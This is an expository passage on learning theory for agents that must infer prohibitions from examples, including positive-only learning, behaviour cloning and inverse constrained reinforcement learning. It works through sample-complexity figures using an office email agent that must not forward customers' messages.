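The closure of the permitted examples is often not one of the candidate rules. For example, the convex hull of some permitted deals is a polygon, but a firm that expects a straight-line trade-off may want the learner to return a straight line. Theorists call a learner "proper" if it always outputs a rule from the class. Requiring a learner to be proper doesn't change which classes are learnable from both permitted and forbidden examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that it does change which classes are learnable from permitted examples alone.

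One of their examples can be restated as a rule about suppliers. Suppose the rule lets staff write only to the printer, only to the courier, or to the printer, the courier and exactly one other supplier from an unlimited list. The archive contains plenty of messages to the printer and the courier, and none to anyone else. The closure permits only those two, but no candidate rule does, so a proper learner, which must choose a candidate, has to add a third supplier without knowing which. If it draws one at random from 2,000 names, it permits any particular forbidden supplier with a probability of at most 1 in 2,000. Its expected error from this guess is at most 0.05%, and the chance that this error exceeds 1% is at most 5%.

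Uniform exterior separability is the condition that makes such guessing possible for any sample. For every small share η, there must be a fixed number M such that any set of permitted examples has a list of M candidates that all fit it. At most a share η of the list may permit any given action outside the closure. In the supplier example, a list of 2,000 candidates achieves an η of 1/2,000. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a proper learner exists exactly when the class meets this condition and has a finite VC dimension, and that about d/ε examples are then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The supplier class is also a counterexample to Natarajan's conjecture that proper learning requires an intersection-closed class even if the learner may commit a few violations.

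For some classes, a proper learner has to make random choices. In the supplier example it doesn't, because it can use the number of messages to the printer to pick the third name. A follow-up, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026), describes a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a proper learner without randomness exists. The class needs an enormous, uncountable set of cases. When the set of cases is countable, as the set of all possible emails is, a proper learner without randomness exists exactly when the class meets the two conditions above and the closure of each individual example is itself a candidate.

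Requiring a proper rule makes the office agent less safe, because the agent then has to permit the third supplier without any evidence that it is allowed. If the agent may output any rule, it can permit only the printer and the courier.

### Adding cases that nobody has judged

A learner can also use unlabelled cases, which are possible actions without a verdict. For the office agent, these could be a random sample of the messages that staff had occasion to send outside the firm, whether or not they did. The firm might collect them by pairing each outside request in its inbox with the stored message that would answer it. One pair would be the contractor's request for the background to a complaint and the customer's email. Nobody has to decide whether forwarding the email would have been right. The permitted examples still come from the sent-mail archive.

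In this setting, called positive-and-unlabelled learning, the learner considers the candidate rules that permit every permitted example and chooses the one that permits the fewest unlabelled cases. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyses this method, which dates from 2002. The chosen rule wrongly forbids few permitted cases because it fits many permitted examples. It also wrongly permits few forbidden cases. The true rule fits the same examples, so the chosen rule can't permit more unlabelled cases than the true rule does. For each forbidden case in the pool that the chosen rule permits, it must therefore forbid a different permitted case, and it forbids few of those.

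Adding unlabelled cases to the permitted examples solves the half-plane problem. At the firm that forbids only p, half the unlabelled cases are at p but none of the permitted examples are, so the learner chooses a line that separates p from the permitted examples. A learner can learn any class of finite VC dimension d this way from about d/ε permitted and d/ε unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mansouri and Ben-David also prove that some unlabelled cases are necessary exactly when the intersections of candidates have infinite VC dimension.

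The office agent needs only one exposure among its unlabelled cases to prefer "never forward a customer's message outside the firm" to "forward whatever you like". If those cases are ordinary tasks and 1 in 200 contains an exposure, 598 tasks give a 95% chance of including at least one.

These results assume that the permitted examples are a random sample of all permitted cases. A sent-mail archive may not be one, since staff might handle some permitted requests by telephone. If a kind of permitted message appears in the archive at only a tenth of its rate among all permitted cases, the learner may need ten times as many permitted examples. A worse problem arises if no candidate rule fits perfectly and the learner doesn't know what share of cases is permitted. Mansouri and Ben-David show that the best possible guarantee is then a multiple of the best candidate's error. That multiple is the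 larger of the permitted and forbidden shares divided by the smaller, so it is 199 if 1 case in 200 is forbidden.

### Unlabelled cases from somewhere else

A firm may not have a random sample of the cases its agent will meet, and might use another firm's requests or a public collection of emails instead. Lee and colleagues asked how closely such a reference collection has to resemble the real cases. Their answer is a condition called smoothness. In its simplest form, it requires that for every set S of cases,

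(share of real cases in S) ≤ (share of reference cases in S) / σ

where σ (sigma) is a known number between 0 and 1. If half of the reference collection comes from the firm's own requests and half from an unrelated source, σ is 1/2. The collection may contain any amount of irrelevant material, as long as nothing that comes up in the agent's work is missing or much too rare. A more general version of the condition allows the reference share to be smaller still, at the cost of more examples.

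With a smooth reference collection, any class of finite VC dimension d can be learned from about d/(εσ)² permitted examples and the same number of reference cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the allowed error and σ measures how smooth the collection is. Without σ, this is the VC/ε² rate. For half-planes (d = 3), with ε at 1% and σ at 1/2, the formula gives about 120,000 of each, ignoring constant factors.

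Choosing a single candidate rule that fits the data no longer works, even if it permits as few reference cases as possible. The following example is adapted from Lee and colleagues, who use one-sided limits. Suppose each candidate rule sets either an earliest or a latest time for calling customers. At one firm, occasions to call arise between 5:00 and 17:00, and the rule is not to call before 9:00. At another, they arise between 9:00 and 21:00, and the rule is not to call after 17:00. Both firms' permitted calls are spread evenly from 9:00 to 17:00, and both use a reference collection spread evenly from 5:00 to 21:00. The two firms therefore produce identical data, but any single limit is wrong about at least a third of the occasions to call at one of them.

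A rule that permits calls only between 9:00 and 17:00 is right about both early and late calls, but it combines two candidates. Lee and colleagues' method finds such combinations in rounds. It first considers the candidates that permit every permitted example and chooses the one that permits the fewest reference cases, such as "not before 9:00". It then deletes the reference cases that this candidate forbids and chooses again using the remaining cases, which gives "not after 17:00". After about 1/(εσ) rounds, the method permits only what all the chosen candidates permit.

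No round deletes more cases than the one before, so the last round deletes very few. The true rule was available in that round and would have deleted no more than the chosen candidate did, so few forbidden cases can remain. But the false prohibitions from all the rounds add up, so each chosen candidate must wrongly forbid no more than about (εσ)² of the permitted cases. This extra precision is why the number of examples includes a square.

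The number of examples needed falls to about d/(εσ²), the VC/ε rate, if we also assume that no kind of case in the reference collection is absent from the agent's real work or much rarer there. Lee and colleagues consider this a much stronger assumption, because material from an unreliable source is likely to break it. It is not known whether a learner can reach the faster rate without it.

Unlike the closure method, the methods that use unlabelled cases can all permit some forbidden actions, and ε limits only their total error. If the cases are ordinary tasks, keeping the office agent's violation rate to 1% requires an ε of 0.005%, which makes 1/ε 20,000 and 1/ε² 400 million.

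## Obeying a rule by copying demonstrations

An agent can obey a rule without knowing it. The learners in the previous section had to work out which of all the possible actions were permitted. An agent needs only one permitted action for each situation it meets, and if an employee has already faced the same situation, the agent can do what the employee did. Suppose a contractor once asked for the background to a complaint and the employee replied with a short summary. An agent that also sends a summary obeys the rule against forwarding customers' messages, even if it has never considered forwarding them.

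Learning by copying demonstrations is called behaviour cloning. It treats each situation in a demonstration as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label, so any technique for learning from labelled examples can be applied. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple version with a finite number of situations. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner makes errors only in situations that nobody demonstrated.

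### Situations that nobody demonstrated

The total probability of the situations that don't occur in the examples is the missing mass. A short calculation gives its expected size:

1. A situation that comes up with probability w is absent from N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − w)^N.
2. It adds w to the missing mass when it is absent and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds w(1 − w)^N.
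3. The expected missing mass is the sum of w(1 − w)^N over all situations.
4. Each term is largest when w is 1/(N + 1), and even then it is less than 0.37/N. With |S| situations, the expected missing mass is therefore less than 0.37 × |S|/N.

Very common situations add little to the expected missing mass because they almost always appear in the demonstrations, and very rare ones add little because they hardly ever come up later. With N demonstrations, the situations that add the most are those that come up about once in N tasks. Getting the expected missing mass down to 1% takes about 4,600 demonstrations for 1,000 equally common situations, as it did for the 1,000 addresses in the previous section. It takes about 36,800 if one situation accounts for 97% of the work and the other 999 each come up once in about 36,800 tasks.

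A firm can estimate its missing mass without knowing any of these probabilities, by calculating the share of demonstrations whose situation occurs only once in the archive. This is a good estimate because each of those situations would have been new to a learner trained on all the other demonstrations.

For the office agent, the situations that matter are exposures, which come up in a fraction q = 1/200 of tasks. The chance that N demonstrated tasks contain no exposure is (1 − q)^N. With 500 demonstrations that is 0.995^500, or about 8%, although an archive of that size contains 2.5 exposures on average. Reducing the chance to 1% takes 919 demonstrations.

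If a hundred firms each recorded 500 tasks, about eight of their agents would have no exposure to copy. Those agents would break the rule at 1 exposure in 5, as an agent without the rule does. If all exposures were alike, the other agents would never break it. The average violation rate would then be 1.6%, although each agent's own rate would be either 20% or 0%.

Exposures are rarely all alike, however. If they come in ten equally common kinds, such as requests from contractors, journalists and former employees, and the agent can't apply what it learned about one kind to another, each kind comes up in 1 task of 2,000. After 500 demonstrations, the agent has on average seen only 22% of the kinds, and its expected violation rate is still about 16%. Reducing that to 1% takes about 6,000 demonstrations. An agent that generalises between situations might need fewer, but it could also generalise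 wrongly. In most ordinary tasks the employee sent people what they asked for, so an agent that copies the most similar ordinary task may forward the message.

### How mistakes add up over a long task

Most office tasks take several steps, and one wrong step can put the agent in a situation that employees avoid. For example, careful employees might never paste a customer's email into a draft addressed to a contractor, so their demonstrations wouldn't show what to do with such a draft. An agent that pastes in the email at step 2 would then have no example to copy at step 3.

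Rajaraman and colleagues measured the effect of task length by letting each of a task's H steps earn a reward between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the difference between the demonstrator's expected total reward and its own. They proved that the expected loss of behaviour cloning is at most of the order of

|S|H²/N

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. Suppose the learner chooses a wrong action at 1 step in 1,000 and earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. It then loses an average of about 0.21 of the 20 available points in a 20-step task. In a 40-step task, it is about twice as likely to make a mistake, and the mistake spoils about twice as many steps, so it loses about 0.81. The rest of the formula, |S|/N, is the expected missing mass at each step.

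Rajaraman and colleagues proved that letting a learner practise while the demonstrator answers its questions doesn't improve the worst case. In their example, each situation has one right action, which leads to a new situation drawn at random. Every other action leads to a dead end, where the learner earns nothing and learns nothing more until the task is over. If the learner asks what to do and follows the answer, it gets the same record a demonstration would have given. If it does anything else, it learns less. N practice tasks therefore can't teach it more than N demonstrations. Few office mistakes are that final. An agent can delete a bad draft, for example, though it can't take back an email it has sent.

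A learner does better if it knows in advance what each action leads to, as it would with an accurate simulator. The algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues designed for this case copies the demonstrator wherever it can. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that make its own attempts resemble a second batch of demonstrations as closely as possible. Its loss is at most of the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N. For a 20-step task, this bound is about 4.5 times smaller than the one for copying alone, ignoring constants.

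### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Task length often makes no difference at all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied a learner that has a finite list Π of policies and chooses the one that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. If the list includes the demonstrator's policy, and that policy involves no randomness, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

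8B × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

where B is the largest total reward a task can earn. H does not appear in the formula.

The proof counts whole tasks instead of steps. Until the learner first departs from what the demonstrator would do, both go through the same situations. The learner therefore departs at some point in the same share of its own tasks as it would have in the demonstrator's tasks, and the demonstrations are a direct sample of the demonstrator's tasks. The loss on a task with a departure is at most B.

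Suppose the firm gives a task 1 point if it contains no leak and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. If the list contains 1,000 deterministic policies, the earlier figure for 1,000 candidate rules applies, with whole tasks as the examples. After 991 demonstrations, the firm can be 95% sure that its agent departs from the demonstrator in at most 1% of tasks, whether the tasks have 5 steps or 500. But only 0.5% of tasks contain an exposure, so the agent could still depart from the demonstrator in all of those.

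The two results differ because Rajaraman and colleagues allow many more policies. In their setting the demonstrator may follow a different policy at each step, so learning how to handle a complaint at step 3 doesn't help at step 4. The logarithm of the number of policies then grows in proportion to H, which adds one factor of H. A second factor appears if every step can earn reward, because B is then as large as H. The office agent's rule is the same at every step, and a single leak spoils a task, so neither factor has to apply.

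Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to copy other networks at tasks of adjustable length. In a simulated walking task, the loss did not grow with the number of steps, and in the Atari game BeamRider it fell slightly. It grew when the task was to close brackets in the right order. Longer strings of brackets require a more complex policy, which has the same effect as a longer list of candidates.

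Length can also matter if no policy on the list matches the demonstrator's. If even the best policy on the list is wrong at a fraction τ of steps, the loss can be on the order of BHτ, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

Demonstrators who act partly at random cause a different problem. Suppose the employees themselves forward the customer's message at 10% of exposures. An agent that copies the proportion it sees will copy these lapses too, however many demonstrations it gets. After 100 exposures, its violation rate will typically be between 7% and 13%. Across many firms the average is 10%, the same as the employees' rate, so the expected loss is zero. But the gap between the agent's rate and the employees' at any one firm shrinks only as 1/√N. This is why Rajaraman and colleagues could prove that the expected loss still falls almost as 1/N with random demonstrators, while Foster and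 colleagues proved that in some problems every learner has at least a 1 in 8 chance of a loss of order 1/√N.

### More than one acceptable action

An employee who can't forward a complaint might send a summary, telephone the contractor or ask the customer for permission. An agent that only has to choose one acceptable action doesn't need to match how often the employee chooses each. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that matching this may even be impossible. If every answer to every question is acceptable, the agent has nothing to learn in order to answer acceptably, but with an unlimited number of questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to match one person's mix of answers.

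They therefore make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among acceptable answers. They assume only that the true reward function is in a finite list R of candidates, each of which specifies the acceptable answers in each situation.

Developers usually train language models on demonstrations by choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. This method can fail badly here. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only summaries, while another accepts both summaries and forwarded messages. The first rule is the true one, and the employees always send summaries. A policy that sends summaries in the demonstrated situations and forwards the message in all others fits the demonstrations perfectly, so the learner may choose it. If there are so many possible situations that nearly every new one is missing from the demonstrations, the agent will then break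 the rule almost every time.

One possible repair is to allow each candidate only one policy, which chooses evenly among the answers that candidate accepts. This solves the problem with summaries, because the summaries-only policy gives summaries a higher probability. But Joshi and colleagues proved that it fails in other cases. Suppose the true candidate accepts 101 answers, a false one accepts 100, and they share only the answer employees always give. The false candidate's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/100, while the true candidate's policy gives it 1/101. The learner therefore picks the false candidate and is wrong 99% of the time, even after a million demonstrations.

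A safer approach is to choose the answer that most of the remaining candidates accept. In the first example that is a summary, which both candidates accept, so the learner keeps the rule without finding out which candidate is true. A simple majority vote can still need about as many demonstrations as there are candidates, because each mistake may eliminate only one of them. The learner that Joshi and colleagues designed uses a weighted vote instead:

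1. It gives every candidate a weight of 1.
2. In each new situation, it picks the answer with the largest total weight of candidates that accept it.
3. It then sees the demonstrator's answer and discards every candidate that rejects it.
4. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

Step 4 adds weight only to candidates that accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's. Step 3 removes at least as much weight, because no answer had more weight than the learner's. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value, |R|. The learner never discards the true candidate and doubles its weight after every mistake, so it can make at most log₂|R| mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, it makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong.

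After N demonstrations, the learner's final policy is to pick one of its N successive versions at random for each new task. Its expected error is at most log₂|R|/N, so with 1,000 candidates, 900 demonstrations bring it down to about 1%. Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and falls at the same rate, with larger constants. If the demonstrators sometimes give bad answers, a gentler version of the method comes within ε of their performance after about log|R|/ε² demonstrations.

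The method keeps a separate weight for every candidate, which is impractical when the candidates are all the possible settings of a neural network. It also never selects a single candidate, so inferring what the rule is remains a separate problem for the firm.

### When one correct answer reveals too little

Many classes of rules are infinite, and for these a demonstration can be much less informative than a full list of the acceptable answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies classes in which each situation has at most ℓ correct answers. When the number of possible answers is finite, any learnable class can be learned to an error rate of ε from about 1/ε full lists, but can require about 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations that each show one correct answer. With ℓ = 2, cutting the error tenfold then takes about ten times as many full lists, but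 up to a hundred times as many demonstrations.

Their construction for ℓ = 2 can be restated as an office example. A firm has 100 kinds of request and 100 departments, which makes 10,000 equally common combinations. It has two standard replies, A and B, and both are nearly always acceptable. But for one unknown kind of request, A is acceptable only in some departments, and in one unknown department, B is acceptable only for some kinds of request. Employees always send the same reply for a given combination. That reply is always acceptable, but the choice between A and B otherwise looks like the result of a coin toss.

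The learner can't tell from the employees' replies which request or department is the exception. When nobody has demonstrated a combination, the learner's reply has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and the learner can reduce that chance only by waiting for a demonstration of the same combination. It takes about 6,900 demonstrations to cover half of the combinations, which halves the error rate.

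If a teacher instead lists every acceptable reply, the learner will need about 200 examples on average to see a case where only B is acceptable, which identifies the exceptional kind of request. From then on it can send B for that kind and A for all others, and it will be wrong in at most one combination out of 10,000. To get the same contrast at a tenth of the error, the firm would need ten times as many kinds of request and ten times as many departments, so a hundred times as many combinations.

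For some classes of rules, no number of demonstrations is enough. In another example from Hanneke and colleagues, the demonstrator never shows one of three labels. Suppose staff can answer a query by telephone, letter or email. One candidate rule always allows letters and emails and always forbids calls. Each of the other candidates always allows calls, plus either a letter or an email depending on the kind of query. An employee who never telephones could produce the same record under the rule that forbids calls as under one that allows them.

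When a new kind of query arrives, the learner has no safe reply. Calls might be forbidden, and if they aren't, either a letter or an email is wrong. If there is a 1 in 3 chance that calls are forbidden, and letters and emails are otherwise equally likely to be wrong, each of the three replies has a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong. With an unlimited number of kinds of query, for any number of demonstrations there are distributions under which most queries are new. But a single answer to whether staff may telephone would solve the problem, because the learner could then always telephone if calls are allowed and always send a letter if they aren't.

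These results are compatible with the log|R|/N bound. The bound doesn't apply to the telephone example, which has infinitely many candidates. The example with 10,000 combinations has about 2^212 distinct candidates, so the weighted vote could make up to 212 mistakes. If the target error falls tenfold and the numbers of requests and departments grow to match, log|R| grows about tenfold and log|R|/ε about a hundredfold. Hanneke and colleagues also note that their result concerns the worst classes, and that other classes of the same complexity need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

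The bound of 1/ε^ℓ is of little use for an agent that writes emails if every acceptable wording counts as a separate answer, because ℓ is then very large. The bound for finite lists doesn't depend on the number of acceptable answers, so it suits free text better. The exponent matters more when the firm groups the agent's options into a few types, such as forwarding, summarising and refusing.

### Offering several drafts

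Some systems produce several responses to a prompt, and only the best one counts. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) examines how much this reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the demonstrators are imperfect. A learner that gives one response can need about log|R|/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance. With two or more responses, the number grows only as 1/ε.

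Suppose only one of two replies is acceptable, and employees choose it 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one reply needs about 1,700 demonstrations to be 95% sure which reply employees choose more often, and about four times as many if they choose the acceptable one only 51% of the time. A learner that may give two replies needs no demonstrations, because it can give both.

Adding more responses helps less. With k responses, the part of the required number of demonstrations that depends on the number of candidate reward functions is proportional to log|R|/log k, so going from 2 responses to 16 divides that part by four. Chakraborty and Ma found that this saving can disappear if the learner has to do well under every candidate reward function at once, although the number of demonstrations still grows only as 1/ε.

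An office agent gets this benefit only if someone chooses among its drafts. If an employee reads two drafts and sends the better one, a draft that forwards the customer's message does no harm as long as the employee notices the problem. If the agent sends both replies itself, one bad reply breaks the rule.

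## Inferring a rule from what a purposeful agent avoids

Suppose a contractor needs the background to a complaint by noon. An employee could forward the customer's email in ten seconds but instead spends fifteen minutes writing a summary. Anyone who knows that the employee likes to finish quickly can guess that a rule forbids forwarding the email. An agent that only copies demonstrations would learn to write summaries, but it would infer nothing from the employee's decision not to forward the email.

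Inverse constrained reinforcement learning treats that unused shortcut as evidence of a rule. It infers the rules from a known reward and some demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and any rules and works out a policy. The learner has to estimate what the demonstrator would have done without the rule, because avoiding an option is weak evidence of a rule if the demonstrator had little reason to choose it anyway.

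### How much one clean demonstration proves

Scobee and Sastry made this estimate with the maximum-entropy model in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and most later methods also use this model. It describes a demonstrator who usually, but not always, chooses well. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, so a trajectory worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an employee at an exposure can only forward the message or summarise it. If forwarding is worth 1.39 points less than summarising, an employee without the rule would forward the message 1 time in 5, which is the temptation in the running example. If forwarding is worth 2.20 points more, the temptation is 9 in 10.

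The model gives the strength of the evidence from a clean demonstration, meaning one without a breach:

1. Without the rule, a trajectory has probability e^R/Z, where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories.
2. The rule removes the forbidden trajectories from that sum. Their share of it is p, the expected breach frequency, so the sum shrinks to (1 − p)Z.
3. Each permitted trajectory therefore becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − p).
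4. A clean demonstration is thus 1/(1 − p) times as likely with the rule as without it, and N independent ones favour the rule by (1/(1 − p))^N.
5. A learner that starts with even odds therefore reaches odds of K to 1 after N = ln K / −ln(1 − p) clean demonstrations.

For the office agent, p is 1/1,000, so each clean task multiplies the odds that the rule exists by only about 1.001. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 therefore takes 2,995 clean tasks. If the temptation were 9/10 instead of 1/5, p would be 0.45% and 665 tasks would be enough. In both cases, employees without the rule would on average have broken it about three times in that many tasks, because ln 20 is about 3.

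These figures are for a learner that notices only whether a task contained a breach. If it can also recognise exposures, each exposure without a breach multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1/(1 − t), where t is the temptation, and tasks without an exposure provide no evidence.

| Temptation | Clean tasks needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Clean exposures needed, if the learner recognises them |
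|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 665 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 2,995 | 14 |
| 1/100 | 59,914 | 299 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Recognising exposures helps little when the temptation is 1/5, because 14 exposures still take about 2,800 ordinary tasks to collect. It helps more when the temptation is 9/10, because two exposures take about 400 tasks.

The number of tasks needed also depends on the learner's starting odds. At a temptation of 1/5, a learner that starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the rule needs 7,598 clean tasks instead of 2,995.

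A wrong estimate of what the demonstrator wants does more harm, since it makes the learner confident too soon. Suppose the learner believes that, without a rule, employees would forward the message at 9 exposures in 10, when they would actually forward it at 1 in 5. After 665 clean tasks, the learner puts the odds that a rule exists at 20 to 1, but the evidence supports odds of only about 2 to 1.

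### Rules that leave no trace

A learner usually has many candidate rules. Under the maximum-entropy model, the most likely one removes the most probability without removing any of the demonstrations. If every combination of prohibitions is a candidate, that rule forbids everything nobody demonstrated, making it the strictest rule the demonstrations allow. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the rule from small pieces, each of which forbids one location, one kind of move or one feature of the surroundings. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the piece that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when another piece would improve the fit to the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. The chosen pieces always remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

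Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. Simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, preferring short routes and obeying several prohibitions that the algorithm had to find. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the demonstrated behaviour closely but inferred many false prohibitions. A smaller share of its prohibitions were false when it had more demonstrations or a higher threshold.

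From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found prohibitions of all three kinds, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so agents would rarely have made it even without the ban. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the temptation is zero and demonstrators behave the same with or without the rule.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with people. Scobee and Sastry used other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and had already estimated the walkers' reward from walks across the empty floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it did mark already made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three squares that were free. A lower threshold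 might have filled in the missing squares, but it would have risked marking more free ones.

Missing a rule of this kind does no harm as long as the learner has the same goals and abilities as the demonstrators. An agent that never learned the ban on moving up and to the left has no reason to move that way. The missed rule becomes dangerous when the learner's goals or abilities differ. Employees may never have copied ten thousand customers' messages into a contractor's database because it would take weeks. A software agent could do it in a minute, and the employees' records would contain no evidence of a rule against it.

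### Rules that people sometimes break

The methods so far require every demonstration to follow the rule. If one employee forwards one complaint in an emergency, the learner must discard every candidate rule that forbids this and settle for a weaker one.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a rule as a penalty that people will sometimes accept. The learner predicts how often each location, move and feature should occur in the demonstrations. It raises the penalty on anything that occurs less often than predicted, lowers the penalty on anything that occurs more often, and repeats this until its predictions match the demonstrations.

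Suppose employees would forward the message on 20% of exposures without the rule, but forward it on only 2% with the rule. A penalty of 2.51 points accounts for the difference. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of this penalty over no penalty, a learner needs about 20 exposures on average, compared with 14 if nobody ever breaks the rule. Occasional lapses therefore require fairly few extra examples.

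The drawback is that the agent will break the rule more often when forwarding is worth more. If an urgent request made forwarding worth 3 points more than usual, an agent with this penalty would forward the message 29% of the time. That is reasonable if employees really do weigh the rule against urgency, but a serious fault if the 2% were mistakes.

Glazier and colleagues tested their method on random grids where one move in ten did not go as intended and the penalty was 50 points for entering a forbidden square, compared with 4 for an ordinary step. Across ten sets of 100 demonstrations, false prohibitions fell sharply as the learner saw more of each set. An earlier version of the work, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), found that missed rules also became rarer. On Scobee and Sastry's grid,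 its method did better than their algorithm with few demonstrations and about as well with more.

Glazier and colleagues don't report missed rules in their 2022 paper. They argue that counting them would be misleading, since no demonstration can reveal that a square is forbidden if no reasonable path goes near it. Their falling error curves are therefore evidence only about false prohibitions, and offer little reassurance to a firm worried about violations.

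### Demonstrators whose aims nobody knows

A learner often doesn't know what the demonstrators want. Drivers at a junction may be turning left or right, and some like to go faster than others, yet they all keep to the same limits. CoCoRL, the cautious method of Lindner and colleagues, learns these shared limits without knowing any demonstrator's reward.

CoCoRL represents each demonstrated policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's average totals, such as time spent speeding or driving too close to another car. The limits are caps on weighted sums of these totals. The method accepts mixtures of the demonstrated policies, which form the convex hull of the points. For the office agent, one coordinate could be the number of customers' messages forwarded outside the firm. Employees who keep the rule forward none, so this coordinate is zero for every policy in the hull.

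Safety needs no minimum number of demonstrations, but usefulness does. Suppose the demonstrators and the learner draw their aims from the same distribution, rewards are weighted sums of the coordinates, and each demonstrator does as well as the limits allow. The full set of safe policies then has a finite number of corners, f, and each demonstrator's best policy is at one of them. The learner falls short only if its own best corner is one that nobody has demonstrated. Lindner and colleagues prove that the chance of this is at most δ after

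k ≥ log(δ/f) / log(1 − δ/f)

demonstrated policies. With 20 corners and δ at 5%, that is 2,394.

The bound is loose. The chance that the learner needs an undemonstrated corner is the expected missing mass from the previous section, with corners in place of situations. That calculation gives 147 demonstrated policies for the same 20 corners. But the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of coordinates and limits. With 100,000 corners, the bound gives about 29 million demonstrated policies.

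Each of these demonstrations is a whole policy, and the learner usually has to estimate its averages from many recorded trajectories. Suppose there are 5 coordinates, 3 limits and 200 policies, and each step counts 10% less than the one before, so that totals run from 0 to 10. Lindner and colleagues' bound then requires about 23,500 trajectories per policy for the learner to be 95% sure of exceeding no limit by more than 0.1. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it shows that the number of demonstrations can greatly understate the amount of data needed.

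In a driving simulator, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well through a four-way junction. With fewer demonstrations, it still kept to the limits, but sometimes its search found no acceptable policy and the car stood still before the junction. It also stayed safe when the demonstrations showed only left and right turns but the car had to go straight, and when the other drivers became more aggressive.

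Lindner and colleagues compared this with methods that infer a reward and then maximise it. On 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, none of three such methods learned safe policies, even though one of them knew each demonstrator's true reward. In the driving simulator, policies learned through reward inference usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed, probably because a penalty large enough for the old task was too small for the new one.

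### What additional examples buy

A cautious learner can also choose how confident to be that its rule is strict enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for a rule at least as strict as the true one with, say, 80% confidence. The method estimates how likely each trajectory is to be permitted and how uncertain that estimate is, then acts on a pessimistic version of the estimate. With few examples, the uncertainty is large and the rule is strict. As examples accumulate, the method can relax the rule at the same level of confidence.

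Subramanian and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrated trajectories, at 80% confidence. The share of runs with a violation eventually fell below 20% each time, and the reward was higher with more demonstrations. When they used 150 demonstrations and raised the confidence from 30% to 90%, violations became rarer but the reward fell.

More examples mainly help a cautious learner by showing it what it may do, and they do less to make it safer. With more demonstrations, the office agent can learn to send invoices and answer queries that it used to refuse, even if the number of leaks stays the same. A firm that counts only leaks may wrongly conclude that the agent has stopped learning. To measure this progress, the firm has to count false prohibitions.

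A learner's initial safety still depends on its method working as intended. At 70% confidence, Subramanian and colleagues expected violations in fewer than 30% of runs. This held in four of five simulated robot tasks, but not in the fifth, a pendulum task that was difficult for every method they compared. A target of 20% or 30% of runs is also lenient, since the office agent would meet it even if it broke the rule at every exposure.

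Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) ran a harder test in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. They recorded people steering simulated robots with a keyboard and gave each learner the same 40 demonstrations per task. All the learners incurred some safety cost, the simulator's running total of penalties for unsafe behaviour, while the people never did. The table gives the average cost per run for three of the learners: one trained on reward alone, the researchers' own method (SafeQIL), and an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over possible rules (VICRL).

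| Task | Reward alone | SafeQIL | VICRL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Stay within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 0 |

VICRL learned the boundary well, perhaps because a single boundary is a simple rule and the reward gives a robot a strong reason to cross it. Among obstacles, it did worse than the learner trained on reward alone, but VICRL builds on a different training algorithm, which had a cost of 57.2 by itself. It is therefore fairer to conclude that VICRL learned almost nothing about the obstacles. In the last two tasks, it became much safer mainly because it failed to do them. Its average reward for pressing buttons was −14.1, compared with 14.1 for people.

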